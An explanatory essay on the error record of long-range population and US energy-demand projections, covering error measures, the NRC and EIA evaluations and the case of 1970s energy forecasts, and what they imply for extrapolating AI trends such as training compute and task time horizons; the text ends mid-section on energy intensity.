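# What the error record of population and energy projections implies for AI trend extrapolation

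## What are these projections, and how is their error measured?

For generations, governments have planned around long-range projections of population and energy use. The demographer Frank Notestein made the first systematic projection of world population in 1945, and the United Nations published 16 sets of country-by-country projections between 1951 and 1998 (O'Neill, Balk and colleagues, *A Guide to Global Population Projections*, 2001). The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has published an *Annual Energy Outlook* since the early 1980s. Many of the target years have passed, so anyone can compare those projections with what happened.

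Most forecasts of advanced AI are too recent to check against outcomes. Many of them extrapolate trends by fitting a curve to the past values of some quantity, such as the computing power used to train AI models, and extending the curve. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed such methods for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They count the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses. Nobody has a track record in predicting artificial general intelligence, which they define roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, because it has not arrived.

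Demographers have the same problem with their own recent forecasts. *The Accuracy of Past Projections*, a chapter in the National Academies' 2000 review of world population forecasting, acknowledges that these cannot yet be checked against events. It instead examines projections from as early as the 1950s, assuming that the basic method has stayed the same. Applying the error record of population and energy projections to AI extends this approach much further, because both the method and the subject change. To judge whether this is justified, we need to know what the older projections were and what counts as an error in them.

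### Projections and forecasts

A projection is a calculation of future values from stated assumptions. A forecast is a projection that its author offers as what will probably happen. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) takes this distinction from a standard dictionary of demography. A forecast can turn out to be wrong, but a projection is wrong only if it contains an arithmetic error. For example, "If women have 2.1 children each from 2025, the population will reach 50 million" stays true even if women have 1.4.

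EIA treats its long-range results as projections, and its *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) says they "are not predictions of what will happen". The central case, formerly called the Reference case and now the Counterfactual Baseline, assumes that the laws of December 2025 stay in place until 2050. EIA warns readers not to regard it as the most likely of its 11 cases. EIA does use the phrase "our forecast" in its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), whose March edition extended only to 2027.

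Readers mostly ignore the warning. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) observes that analysts and decision makers often take modelled projections as forecasts, with little or no discussion of the uncertainty. Similarly, the UN publishes several population projections that differ in their assumptions about fertility, and many users treat the medium one as the forecast. The National Research Council panel did the same, while noting that some demographers avoid the word "forecast" because it conveys more confidence than is warranted.

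Scoring EIA's Reference case as a forecast is a little hard on the agency but fair to the way people use its numbers. The case holds current laws fixed, and EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) explains that this rule pushes some errors in a known direction. New laws have generally lowered energy intensity, the energy used per unit of economic output, so the Reference case has usually put it too high. Tax credits for wind and solar power expired on schedule in the model, but Congress kept extending them, so the projections of renewable energy were too low. Some of the error therefore comes from the rule and is weak evidence about the agency's judgement. But a utility that relied on the Reference case to size a power station would have built the wrong size whatever the cause of the error, and EIA itself has long compared the case with outcomes in its retrospective reviews.

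People can easily make the same mistake with AI extrapolations. Sarma and colleagues write that AI agents could carry out week-long pieces of work by the late 2020s if the longer-run trend holds. This is a projection, and anyone who repeats it without that condition turns it into a forecast.

### How demographers build a population projection

All long-term projections of world population use what demographers call the cohort-component method, according to O'Neill and colleagues. The demographer starts from a count of people by age and sex, usually in five-year age groups, and moves every group forward five years at a time:

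people aged 20–24 in 2005 = people aged 15–19 in 2000 × share who survive the five years + net migrants

If a country has 1,000,000 girls aged 15 to 19, 99.5 percent of them survive the next five years, and 10,000 more arrive than leave, it will then have 1,005,000 women aged 20 to 24. To estimate births, which supply the youngest group, the demographer multiplies the number of women at each childbearing age by an assumed fertility rate, then splits the babies by an assumed sex ratio, typically about 1.05 boys to each girl. The next five-year step starts from the resulting population.

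The English economist Edwin Cannan proposed the method in 1895, and it has changed little since Notestein applied it to the whole world. The uncertainty comes not from the arithmetic but from the starting count and the assumed rates of birth, death and migration, which agencies have mostly set by expert opinion. For births, they have often used a levelling assumption, meaning one under which a current trend soon slows, stops or reverses. Around 2000, forecasters typically assumed that fertility in high-fertility countries would fall to replacement level (the births per woman needed for each generation to replace itself, about 2.1 in rich countries) and then stay there. They often assumed that fertility in low-fertility countries would rise back towards the same level.

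The cohort-component method also benefits from the fact that, at current life expectancies, most people alive today will still be alive in three or four decades, so the starting count already includes much of the future population. Before the mid-20th century, the few people who projected world population applied a growth rate to the total. Most extrapolations of AI trends are closer to that older practice than to the cohort-component method.

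### How analysts project energy demand

Energy forecasters have no single agreed method. In *What Can History Teach Us?*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) sort long-range energy forecasts by technique, and each technique rests on its own assumptions about how the world works.

The oldest method is trend projection, in which an analyst plots energy use against time or gross domestic product (GDP) and extends the line. This works while the structure of the economy stays the same, but it discourages anyone from asking what drives the trend. In the 1960s Chauncey Starr extrapolated the share of American energy used to generate electricity, which had grown exponentially at 2.6 percent a year. A share cannot exceed 100 percent, so the growth had to slow at some point, but Starr did not discuss in his article when that would happen.

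Econometric models use regression on historical data to relate energy use to several variables, such as prices and incomes. They look more sophisticated than trend extrapolation but share its main weakness, because they depend on past relationships continuing to hold. Craig and colleagues cite a review of electric utilities' forecasts from 1972 to 1982, which found that econometric techniques did no better than extrapolation and judgement.

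End-use analysis estimates energy demand by working out who uses how much energy and for what. The analyst counts refrigerators, lamps, furnaces and cars, estimates what each consumes, and adds up the results. The counts show when a use of energy is nearing saturation. By the late 1970s, nearly every household in California's Sacramento valley had air conditioning, so planners at the California Energy Commission correctly reasoned that electricity demand could not keep growing at its old pace. The method does not handle interactions between prices and incomes across the wider economy well, and engineers who use it can be too optimistic or too pessimistic about new devices.

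A scenario is a detailed story about a possible future, with or without numbers. In the years before the 1973 oil embargo, the oil company Shell used scenarios to get managers thinking about the growing market power of a few producing countries. Scenarios explore what could happen, usually without assigning probabilities. Trend and econometric methods work best for estimating what is likely if current conditions continue.

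Large agencies mix these techniques. EIA's model has separate modules for fuels, power plants and the main groups of consumers, and takes its economic growth rates from a commercial forecasting firm. EIA runs the model under different assumptions to produce its cases. One case in the 2026 edition extrapolates an AI trend by assuming that the stock of AI servers grows exponentially until 2050.

### The three AI series

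Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Sarma and colleagues report that it has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010 for the most advanced models. Because compute is an input, forecasting what a model can do also requires an assumption about algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given quantity of compute yields.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Developers usually measure models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but a benchmark doesn't stay useful for long. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from about 44 percent in 2020 to over 86 percent by 2024, which leaves little room for extrapolation on a scale that stops at 100. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one score so that models from different years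 can be compared on a common scale. Like degrees Celsius, ECI points have no natural zero, so a forecast's error can be meaningfully stated in points but not as a percentage.

The task time horizon is a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a human professional would need. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model takes. METR estimates the horizon from a model's successes and failures on tasks of many lengths. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of faster growth towards the end.

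### Percentage error, bias and average size

The basic measure compares one forecast with one outcome:

percentage error = 100 × (forecast − actual) / actual

A positive error means the forecast was too high. For a set of *n* forecasts with percentage errors e₁ to eₙ, there are two common averages:

bias = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

mean absolute percentage error = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

In the bias, overestimates and underestimates cancel. The mean absolute percentage error drops the signs first, so it gives the typical size of a miss. The two can tell very different stories about the same forecasts, as with these five invented countries (populations in millions):

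| Country | Forecast | Actual | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 10 | +30 |
| B | 15 | 20 | −25 |
| C | 48 | 40 | +20 |
| D | 40 | 50 | −20 |
| E | 84 | 80 | +5 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The bias is 10/5, or +2 percent, and the mean absolute percentage error is 100/5, or 20 percent. The forecast for the five countries together is exactly right, though the forecast for each country is wrong. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in the total, which is why errors for the world look so much smaller than errors for countries. An accurate total doesn't help someone planning schools in country B. The bias differs from the error in the total because it gives each country equal weight, as it does in the National Academies chapter. If the errors were weighted by actual population, the two would agree.

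EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* (2018) also gives the share of past projections for each quantity that were too high, which is a cruder check on bias. Over many independent projections, an unbiased forecaster should be too high about 50 percent of the time.

Two problems can distort all these averages. First, the "actual" figure is itself an estimate. UN yearbooks revised their figure for the 1950 world population 17 times between 1951 and 1996, so a forecaster may start from the wrong number, which is called base error. Second, percentage errors grow when the actual value is close to zero. EIA's average percentage error for American net imports of natural gas rose to 292 percent as those imports approached zero, more because of the small denominator than because of poor forecasting.

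### Why exponential growth needs log errors

Percentage errors are lopsided. A forecast of double the true value scores +100 percent, while a forecast of half the true value scores only −50. No forecast of a positive quantity can score below −100, and there is no limit in the other direction. For population, where errors are mostly small, this hardly matters. For a quantity that multiplies every year it makes the measure close to useless. The remedy is to take logarithms:

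log error = ln(forecast / actual) = ln(forecast) − ln(actual)

The log error of a projection is the natural logarithm of the projected value divided by the actual value. It is +0.69 for a projection that is double the actual value and −0.69 for one that is half, while the percentage errors are +100 and −50. For small errors the two measures nearly agree, so a 4 percent overestimate has a log error of 0.039. The mean absolute log error is the average of the absolute log errors. Kaack and colleagues used it for energy prices because percentage errors in prices are lopsided, with larger values for overestimates.

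The range for growth in training compute is fourfold to sixfold a year. If a forecaster expects fourfold growth and the true rate is sixfold, then after five years the forecast is 1,024 times the starting value and the actual figure is 7,776 times, an error of −87 percent. If the two rates are swapped, the error is +659 percent, even though the forecaster misjudged growth by the same factor. On the natural log scale the errors are −2.03 and +2.03, so both forecasts are off by a factor of 7.6.

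The log error is also easy to take apart. If both the forecast and the actual series grow at steady rates from the same starting value, then

log error = lead time × (ln of forecast growth factor − ln of actual growth factor)

where lead time is how far ahead the forecast looks. Doubling the lead time to ten years doubles the log error to −4.05. The percentage error only moves from −87 to −98, as if the second five years had done almost no harm.

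Dividing the log error by the actual yearly growth, also in logs, converts it to a timing error. In the example that is 2.03/1.79, or about 1.1 years, because compute passed the 1,024-fold mark after 3.9 years instead of the projected five. People often want this number for AI because they ask *when* a system will reach some level. The same proportional error is a longer timing error when growth is slower. For a task time horizon that doubles every seven months, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two is seven months early or late. World population grew at its fastest, about 2 percent a year, in the late 1960s, and even at that pace an error of a factor of two equals 35 years.

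### Coverage

A careful forecaster gives a range as well as a single number. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, and the test of it is its coverage:

coverage = outcomes inside their intervals / all outcomes

Calibrated 80 percent intervals cover about 80 percent of outcomes. Suppose the forecaster of the five countries had put 20 percent on either side of each forecast and called the result an 80 percent interval. Only the outcomes for C and E fall inside, so coverage is 40 percent. With only five outcomes, this is weak evidence of overconfidence. If the countries were independent, well-calibrated intervals would cover two or fewer of the five outcomes about one time in 17. Even three decades of EIA outlooks give Kaack and colleagues only about 30 data points for each quantity, a sample they call very small.

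High coverage alone proves little, because a forecaster can always get it by making the range very wide. Kaack and colleagues therefore also judge ranges by sharpness, meaning that the narrower of two calibrated ranges is better. The high and low cases in an energy outlook have no stated probability, so strictly speaking they can't be tested for calibration. We can still count how often the actual value fell between them, which is useful to anyone who reads those cases as the limits of what is plausible.

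## How accurate have population projections been?

Projections of world population have usually been accurate to within a few percent, even decades ahead, but projections for individual countries have been much less accurate. The fullest evidence comes from a National Research Council panel that in 2000 checked old projections against later estimates. UN projections of the world's population in 2000, the earliest made in 1958, were off by 2.8 percent on average. For single countries, the average error was 4.8 percent five years ahead and 17 percent thirty years ahead.

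### The National Research Council's evaluation

For the country figures, the panel collected nine sets of projections: four by the UN (from 1973, 1980, 1984 and 1994), four by the World Bank (1972, 1983, 1988 and 1990) and one by the US Census Bureau (1987). All nine used the cohort-component method. Together they contain 1,375 country projections, most with several target years. The panel compared the projected populations at five-year intervals up to 2000 with the figures in the UN's 1998 revision.

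The table gives the averages in percent. The fourth column shows what the average error would have been if every projection had started from the correct population. The last column shows what it would have been with a much cruder method that extends each country's growth rate from the previous five years.

| Lead time (years) | Bias | Mean absolute error | Mean absolute error, base corrected | Mean absolute error, constant growth rate |
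|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.3 | 3.3 | – | – |
| 5 | +0.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | +1.5 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 15 | +2.4 | 9.4 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| 20 | +3.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 14.5 |
| 25 | +3.5 | 14.2 | 12.6 | 18.9 |
| 30 | +5.8 | 17.2 | 15.6 | 22.6 |

The average error grows by roughly 2.5 percentage points for every five years further ahead. A minority of very bad projections raises the average, since the median error is only 2 percent at five years and about 12 percent at thirty. Ten years ahead, projections for eight countries in ten were within 10 percent of the later estimate. Thirty years ahead, one projection in ten was more than 30 percent too high, and another in ten was more than 20 percent too low.

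One reason for caution about the thirty-year figures is that only the World Bank's 1972 projections and the UN's 1973 projections are old enough to provide them, and both cover the same three decades. If those decades were unusually hard or easy to predict, 17 percent may be too high or too low as a general estimate of error. Another reason is that the "actual" population for 2000 was itself a projection, which the UN issued in 1998.

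Projections were least accurate for small countries. In twenty-year projections, the average error was 19 percent for countries with fewer than a million people and 4 percent for those with 100 million or more. Forecasters take more care over the largest countries and sometimes leave out the smallest. The Middle East and North Africa had the largest errors of any region, averaging almost 25 percent in 25-year projections, partly because of migration that nobody had predicted.

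### Why the world total did better

In 1958 the UN projected a world population of 6.28 billion for 2000, which was 3.6 percent above the 6.06 billion it expected four decades later. The later projections were also too high. The 1968 projection had the largest error, at 7 percent, and according to the National Academies chapter none of the others missed by more than 4 percent.

Much of this accuracy comes from country errors cancelling out. In projections twenty years ahead, the average country error was 12.2 percent in size, but the bias was only 3.4 percent. Errors that most countries share don't cancel out. Fertility in several countries fell faster during the 1990s than demographers had expected, which is a major reason all the projections for 2000 were too high.

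Migration is one of the largest sources of error in projections for a single country. But everyone who leaves one country arrives in another, so errors in migration don't change the projected world total as long as the assumed flows add up to zero. Projections of the world total have also been helped by the accuracy of projections for the very large countries, which held about 60 percent of the world's people.

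Populations also turn over slowly. The World Bank calculated in 1998 that about half of the people then alive would still be alive in 2050, when they would make up a third of the population. Age structure also helps forecasters, because a young population keeps growing for decades as its girls reach childbearing age, even if fertility is only at replacement level. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* attributes about 1.4 billion people, or 79 percent of the growth projected by 2054, to this momentum.

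Slow turnover also makes the percentage errors look smaller. World population was already about 2.5 billion in 1950, and forecasters could safely assume that most of those people would survive from one year to the next. The UN's 1958 projection put growth from 1950 to 2000 at about 3.8 billion people, while the later estimate was about 3.6 billion. As a share of growth, the error is about 6 percent, compared with 3.6 percent of total population.

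The panel could not test whether demographers would have done equally well by projecting the world total directly instead of adding up country projections, because agencies don't normally make both kinds of projection at the same time. It thought equal accuracy possible but unlikely, since the data for the whole world, or the forecasts of its birth and death rates, would have to be better than those for the largest single countries.

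### Base error, births, deaths and migration

Many projections started from an inaccurate population figure. On average, the starting figure differed from the later estimate for the same year by about 3 percent. According to the National Academies chapter, this base error explains at least 60 percent of the bias in five-year projections, about 40 percent at ten years, 20 percent at twenty and 10 percent at thirty.

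The decline follows from the arithmetic of growth. With base error included, the earlier formula for the log error becomes roughly

log error = base log error + lead time × error in the yearly growth rate

Suppose a demographer starts with a count that is 3 percent too high and then overstates growth by half a percentage point a year. After five years the log error is 0.03 + 0.025, and more than half of it comes from the starting count. After thirty years it is 0.03 + 0.15, and the starting count accounts for only a sixth.

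The corrected column in the table fits this pattern. With the right starting population, the average five-year error would have halved, while the thirty-year error would have fallen by only about a tenth. The correction makes about a third of the projections for individual countries look worse, because the error in the starting figure had offset another error.

Base error affects estimates of birth and death rates as well as the population count. Demographers' estimates of current fertility were off by 0.3 children per woman on average, and their projections twenty years ahead were off by 0.8. For life expectancy, the average error rose from 1.8 years at the start to about 4 years after two decades. Errors in the starting estimates, rather than failure to foresee change, accounted for half of what the panel could explain about errors in both projected fertility and projected life expectancy.

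To separate the effects of births, deaths and migration, the panel used a regression that predicted each projection's error from the errors in its starting population and in these three components. It then left out one factor at a time and measured how much less of the variation the regression explained. Errors in fertility alone accounted for 4 percent of the variation in population errors at five years and 27 percent at thirty. Errors in mortality never accounted for more than 6 percent. Errors in migration already mattered more than those in fertility and mortality together in the short projections, and they accounted for 25 to 32 percent in projections of ten to thirty years. Errors in the starting population alone accounted for 55 percent at five years and still for 12 percent at 25 and 30 years. The rest of the variation was shared between these factors or unexplained.

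Demographers have been bad at projecting migration. They got the direction right in only about 60 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Even when the direction was right, the projected rate was off from the later estimate by a factor of two or more two-thirds of the time. Until the round of projections that started from 1990, the UN assumed no future migration for most countries. Most of these errors did little harm because most countries' net migration is close to zero.

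Migration errors did not grow with lead time, unlike errors in fertility and life expectancy. Many of the large ones came from sudden events such as wars, which can be as hard to foresee two years ahead as twenty. The National Research Council panel used the term "demographic quake" for a change of at least 2.5 percentage points in a country's yearly growth rate from one five-year period to the next. About two dozen countries had one between 1970 and 2000, including Kuwait, which Iraq invaded, and Liberia, which had a civil war. Population errors for these countries were two to three times as large as for the rest. Leaving them out lowers the average error across all countries by only 1 or 2 percentage points, so most of the average error came from countries that had no demographic quake.

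The errors were also concentrated among the youngest and oldest. In fifteen-year projections for Europe and Northern America, the UN expected 12 percent too many children under five and 12 percent too few people aged 80 and over, because births fell and lives lengthened more than demographers had assumed. For people aged about 15 to 64, errors for the major world regions stayed within 2 percent. This group is easier to project because everyone who will be 15 or older in fifteen years is already alive, and few people die before old age.

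Projections often include too many children and too few old people, but not always. For China, the UN projected too few children and too many old people. For Brazil, it projected too many of both. In Europe and Northern America, the overestimate of children partly offset the underestimate of old people, so the projected total was more accurate than the figures by age group that planners of schools and pensions needed.

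### Useful lead time and the value of better methods

In *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?* (1998), the demographer Nico Keilman reviewed earlier studies of forecasts for industrialised countries. He noted that after fifteen years the projected number of children under five was often up to 30 percent too high, and the number of women aged 85 and over was often at least 15 percent too low. Keilman concluded that the older forecasts were useful for perhaps 10 to 15 years, "but certainly not longer".

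That limit applies to age structures in industrialised countries, not to every population figure. Forecasts of primary school enrolment become unreliable after about five years, when the pupils start to include children who weren't born when the forecast was made. The number of 40-year-olds can be forecast much further ahead, and projections of the world total stayed reasonably accurate for forty years.

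More sophisticated forecasting methods seem to have improved accuracy less than one might expect. Keilman reports that detailed studies of a few countries found only a weak link between introducing such methods and gains in accuracy. The National Research Council panel found something similar when it examined Wheeler's 1984 projections for eight large developing countries, which used a system of simultaneous equations instead of the cohort-component method. Wheeler's projections were less biased than the UN's from 1978, but their average size of error did not differ significantly at any lead time. With eight countries, only a large difference would have been detectable.

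The comparison with constant growth rates is more informative because it covers far more countries. The simulated projections in the last column of the table all start from the correct population, so they should be compared with the base-corrected column. At five years, the demographers' average error was 2.4 percent and the crude extrapolation's was 2.6 percent. At ten years, the errors were 5.0 and 5.7 percent. The demographers were clearly more accurate only at longer lead times, with about a third less error at 25 years.

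Simply extending the recent trend was therefore nearly as accurate as a full demographic projection for five or ten years, but clearly less accurate after twenty. The two sets of projections do not cover exactly the same countries and years, so small differences mean little, but the gap at long lead times is large. The comparison doesn't show how much of that gap came from the cohort-component method, which takes account of age structure, and how much came from the demographers' assumptions that birth rates would change.

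### Has accuracy improved?

UN population projections clearly became more accurate over their first two decades. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz found in 1981 that UN forecasts from the late 1960s had only about two-thirds the error of those from the late 1950s. Keilman examined 12 sets of UN projections made between 1951 and 1988 and also found a clear trend towards greater accuracy. The first sets started from too small a population, largely because the UN underestimated China by about 100 million people until it had the results of the 1953 census. The 1958 set overstated the world's yearly death rate by an average of 7 deaths per 1,000 people, compared with about 0.6 in the sets that started from 1965 or later.

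Whether accuracy has improved since the 1970s is harder to say. The National Research Council's figures for the four UN sets look encouraging at first:

| UN projections made in | Average base error (%) | Average error at 10 years (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 4.1 | 9.3 |
| 1980 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| 1984 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| 1994 | 1.5 | 4.1 |

The ten-year error more than halved, but the base error fell too, and the best result, for the 1994 projections, is the least reliable. The panel scored those projections against UN estimates made only four years later, which may share mistakes that nobody had yet discovered. A regression that included all nine sets of projections, region, country size and several other factors showed less improvement. Moving from a five-year to a thirty-year lead time raised the expected error by nearly eight percentage points, while the gap between the best and worst sets was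 about two. The panel concluded that recent projections for 2000 looked better mainly because they were made closer to that year.

Much of the traceable improvement came from better estimates of the current population. Keilman found that the UN's starting figures for the 1960s and 1970s understated the number of old people by up to 8 percent. In the 1980s, the starting figures for almost every age group were within 1 percent of later estimates. Projected growth rates also became more accurate, partly because unexpected falls in birth rates caused smaller errors.

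These assessments can change when the historical data are revised. A 1979 study found that the UN's projections had overestimated China's population growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Keilman compared the same projections with newer data and found that they had underestimated it. Between 1975 and 1980, the estimate of China's 1975 population had risen from 839 million to 895 million.

### The UN's record since 2000

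Later outcomes have confirmed the good record for the world total. *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (Hannah Ritchie, Our World in Data, 2023) compares UN projections going back to 1968 with the UN's 2022 estimates. Most were within 1 or 2 percent and none was off by more than 5. The panel in 2000 put the error in the 1968 projection for 2000 at 7 percent. The figures may differ because the UN has since revised its estimates of past population. An error of 1 percent is near the limit of what anyone can measure, since the UN and the US Census Bureau differ by 0.8 percent on the world's population in 2023.

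Projections for 2100 cannot yet be checked against the actual population, only against later projections. In 2019 the UN expected 10.9 billion people in 2100, with the number still rising. In 2022 it expected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the 2080s. The 2024 revision lowered the peak to 10.3 billion and projected 10.2 billion for 2100, about 700 million or 6 percent fewer than the UN had expected a decade earlier. The UN attributes the earlier peak partly to unexpectedly low fertility in some of the largest countries, particularly China.

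Ten years of new data changed the projection by 6 percent, and more than seventy-five years remain, so it would be unwise to expect the 2.8 percent accuracy that the UN achieved for 2000. The revision itself doesn't count as an error, because the old figure could still turn out to be closer.

There has been no 2026 revision. In October 2026 the UN Population Division still listed the 2024 edition as its flagship report. The next edition is expected in mid-2027 (Engelman 2026, *Demographic and Contraceptive Research Technology and Education to Support Sustainable Population Dynamics*).

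In August 2026 the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author projected that world population would peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report. The UN's 2024 revision implies nearly 10 billion people by then. If the lower projection proves right, the UN's will have been about 10 percent too high at a lead time of some thirty years, a larger error than in any of its projections for 2000.

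Slow population turnover is also less reassuring in light of the lower projection. Adding the 1.4 billion people that the UN expects from momentum to the 8.2 billion alive in 2024 gives 9.6 billion, which is more than that projection's peak. The two figures are compatible because the momentum figure assumes replacement-level fertility, and much of that growth won't happen if fertility is lower. Nobody can yet score either projection, but the disagreement is large for two calculations that start from nearly the same population.

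### Countries with old or disputed censuses

The 2024 revision draws on 1,910 censuses, 79 more than the 2022 revision, according to *Global Population to Peak This Century*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development. But some important countries have old or doubtful counts.

India, the world's most populous country, held its last full census in 2011. The next was due in 2021 but had not begun by November 2024, when Data for India's *Population projections and their track record* appeared. The UN's starting figure for India in 2024 was therefore partly a thirteen-year projection, though regular surveys of births and child deaths help keep it accurate. The UN's record in India is somewhat reassuring, since its projections made five or six years before each of the last three censuses came within about 1 percent of the count.

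India's projections were less accurate for some states than for the country as a whole. The government's 2006 projections for 2011 were off by no more than 2 percent nationally, but they were too low by 6.5 percent for Tamil Nadu and 6.1 percent for Bihar. Official projections for Kerala have been substantially too high since the 1980s. A missing census therefore does more harm to state governments than to people who need only the national total.

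Even a recent census can give a projection the wrong starting population. A check after Bangladesh's 2011 census found that the enumerators had missed about 4 percent of the population, compared with 5 percent in 2001. In Nigeria, people have disputed the national count for decades. Demographers expected the census of November 1991 to find 123 million people, but it found 88 million, so a projection that started from the expected figure would have begun 40 percent too high.

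## How accurate have energy demand projections been?

Forecasts of energy demand have a much worse record than projections of world population. In the 1970s, analysts published dozens of forecasts of how much energy the United States would use in 2000. Almost all were too high, one by nearly a factor of two. EIA's projections since the 1980s have been better for total energy use, especially over the first decade, but this is partly because large errors in the components cancelled out.

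### Forecasts of US energy use in 2000

In 1979 the US Department of Energy published a review of the decade's energy forecasts. Craig and colleagues later added actual US energy use in 2000 to a graph from that review. It was about 103 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), at the very bottom of the forecast range. Almost no forecaster had considered such a low figure plausible.

In 1972, Dupree and West wrote a forecast for the Department of the Interior, the last official one before the oil crises. Energy use had risen in step with GDP for decades, and they expected it to grow by 3.6 percent a year, about as fast as in the previous twenty years. That would have brought it to 201 exajoules in 2000.

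In 1973 Arab oil producers imposed an embargo, and a second oil shock followed in 1979. Americans started using energy more efficiently, and energy use stopped rising in step with GDP. Craig and colleagues treat the failure to foresee this response as a key example of what the forecasters missed. They give figures for four forecasts:

| Forecast | Year made | Projected use in 2000 (exajoules) | Error (%) | Excess growth (points a year) |
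|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, medium case | 1963 | 141 | +37 | 0.8 |
| Dupree and West | 1972 | 201 | +95 | 2.4 |
| Dupree, revised | 1975 | 172 | +67 | 2.1 |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 | +63 | 2.3 |

The last column is the log error divided by the lead time, which is roughly how many percentage points each forecaster added to the true annual growth rate. The 1972 and 1979 forecasts had almost the same yearly error. The 1979 forecast had a much smaller percentage error mostly because it was made seven years closer to 2000.

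The embargo reasonably excuses Dupree and West's error. Shell's planners had considered the possibility of something like it, but nobody could have known when it would happen. Hudson and Jorgenson, however, made their forecast six years after the embargo. They also assumed oil and electricity prices for 2000 that turned out to be about right, so bad price forecasts cannot explain their error. A later analysis by Sanstad and colleagues, cited by Craig and colleagues, found that models of this type gave the correct energy use for 2000 only if the analyst entered prices several times higher than the real ones. The models could not represent technology that improved in response to economic conditions.

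Two other studies from 1979 came closer. *Energy Policies and Their Consequences After 25 Years* (Joskow, 2003) compares their projections with actual energy use in quads, a unit slightly larger than an exajoule. Sam Schurr's team at Resources for the Future projected 114 quads for 2000, and a Ford Foundation group under Hans Landsberg projected about 120. Actual use was 99 quads, so the projections were 15 to 20 percent too high. But they implied growth of 40 to 45 quads from 1976, and use grew by only 25, so the projected growth was 60 to 80 percent too high. As with world population, the percentage error is smaller for the total than for the growth because the total includes the starting amount.

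These two studies were about right on economic growth. GDP grew by 3.2 percent a year, the rate Schurr's team had assumed. The population grew faster than they expected and energy prices ended up lower, both of which should have increased energy use. The error was therefore in energy intensity. Some of the unexpected fall in intensity came from better buildings and appliances, but the economy's makeup also changed. Schurr's team assumed that manufacturing would grow faster than GDP. Instead, its share of GDP fell from 22.5 percent in 1978 to 15.8 percent in 2000, and the most energy-intensive industries, such as metals and paper, shrank as a share of manufacturing.

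Landsberg had also led the 1963 study in the table. Its forecast for 1980 was about right, but only because two errors happened to cancel out. Energy use grew faster than the study expected in the 1960s and much more slowly after the embargo. Anyone who checked the forecast in 1980 would have thought the method worked well, but the study's forecast for 2000 was 37 percent too high.

### Forecasts by advocates

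Some forecasters wanted to persuade people. Craig and colleagues say the US Atomic Energy Commission designed its 1962 forecast of electricity demand to sell nuclear power plants. The commission assumed that electricity use would keep growing at its historical rate and that nuclear plants would become cheaper and take a growing share of the market. Utilities subsidised early orders for nuclear plants, often with considerable government help. After the oil shocks, growth in electricity use dropped to a few percent a year. The cost of nuclear plants did not fall as predicted, and by the 1980s new orders had stopped.

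Chauncey Starr's extrapolation of electricity's share of American energy use contributed to the same optimism. His trend line reached 50 percent in 2000, but the actual share was 33 percent.

The most accurate figure for 2000 also came from an advocate. In 1976 the physicist Amory Lovins published a "soft path" scenario to argue that the country could prosper on much less energy, with efficient technology and renewable sources. Its figure for 2000 almost exactly matched energy use that year. In a survey of energy experts, those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave his study an E for quality, the lowest grade, while those who favoured conservation gave it an A−.

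Lovins saw how much energy the country could save, which most forecasters missed. But the scenario showed energy use already falling by 2000, while actual use was rising by 1.7 percent a year, so the match would not have lasted. It also included no nuclear power and far more renewable energy than the 7 percent the country reached. Lovins offered it as a future the country could choose, so it is a little generous to score it as a successful forecast.

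### Errors that cancelled out

Schurr's team published its forecast by sector, which shows how much a fairly good total can hide:

| Sector | Projected for 2000 (quads) | Actual (quads) | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential | 22.0 | 20.5 | +7 |
| Commercial | 21.8 | 17.2 | +27 |
| Industrial | 47.4 | 32.6 | +45 |
| Transportation | 15.6 | 26.7 | −42 |
| Other | 7.0 | 2.0 | +250 |
| Total | 114 | 99 | +15 |

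The sector errors add up to 37 quads in absolute terms, while the error in the total was only 15. The largest error in industry was in process steam. The team projected 16.4 quads, but the actual figure was about 4. In transportation, they expected Americans to drive 38 percent more miles than in 1976, but the increase was about 150 percent. They also assumed cars would reach the official standard of 27.5 miles per gallon, but the average on the road was 22, and drivers switched to sport utility vehicles, which had to meet a weaker standard. Part of the transportation error was base error, because the team's figure for 1976 was already more than 3 quads below EIA's.

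EIA made the same two mistakes for another two decades. Winebrake and Sakva, in *An evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts*, examined its five-year forecasts from 1982 to 1998. The mean error for total energy use was 0.1 percent, but the forecasts for industry were on average 5.9 percent too high, and those for transportation were 4.5 percent too low.

The 0.1 percent is also a bias, and the typical size of the error was larger. O'Neill and Desai (2003), in *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption*, put it at about 2 percent for lead times of up to nine years, and at 3 to 4 percent for ten to thirteen years. They studied the projections EIA published from 1982 onwards.

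They also split the errors in another way. Energy use equals GDP times energy intensity, so the log errors simply add up:

log error in energy use = log error in GDP + log error in energy intensity

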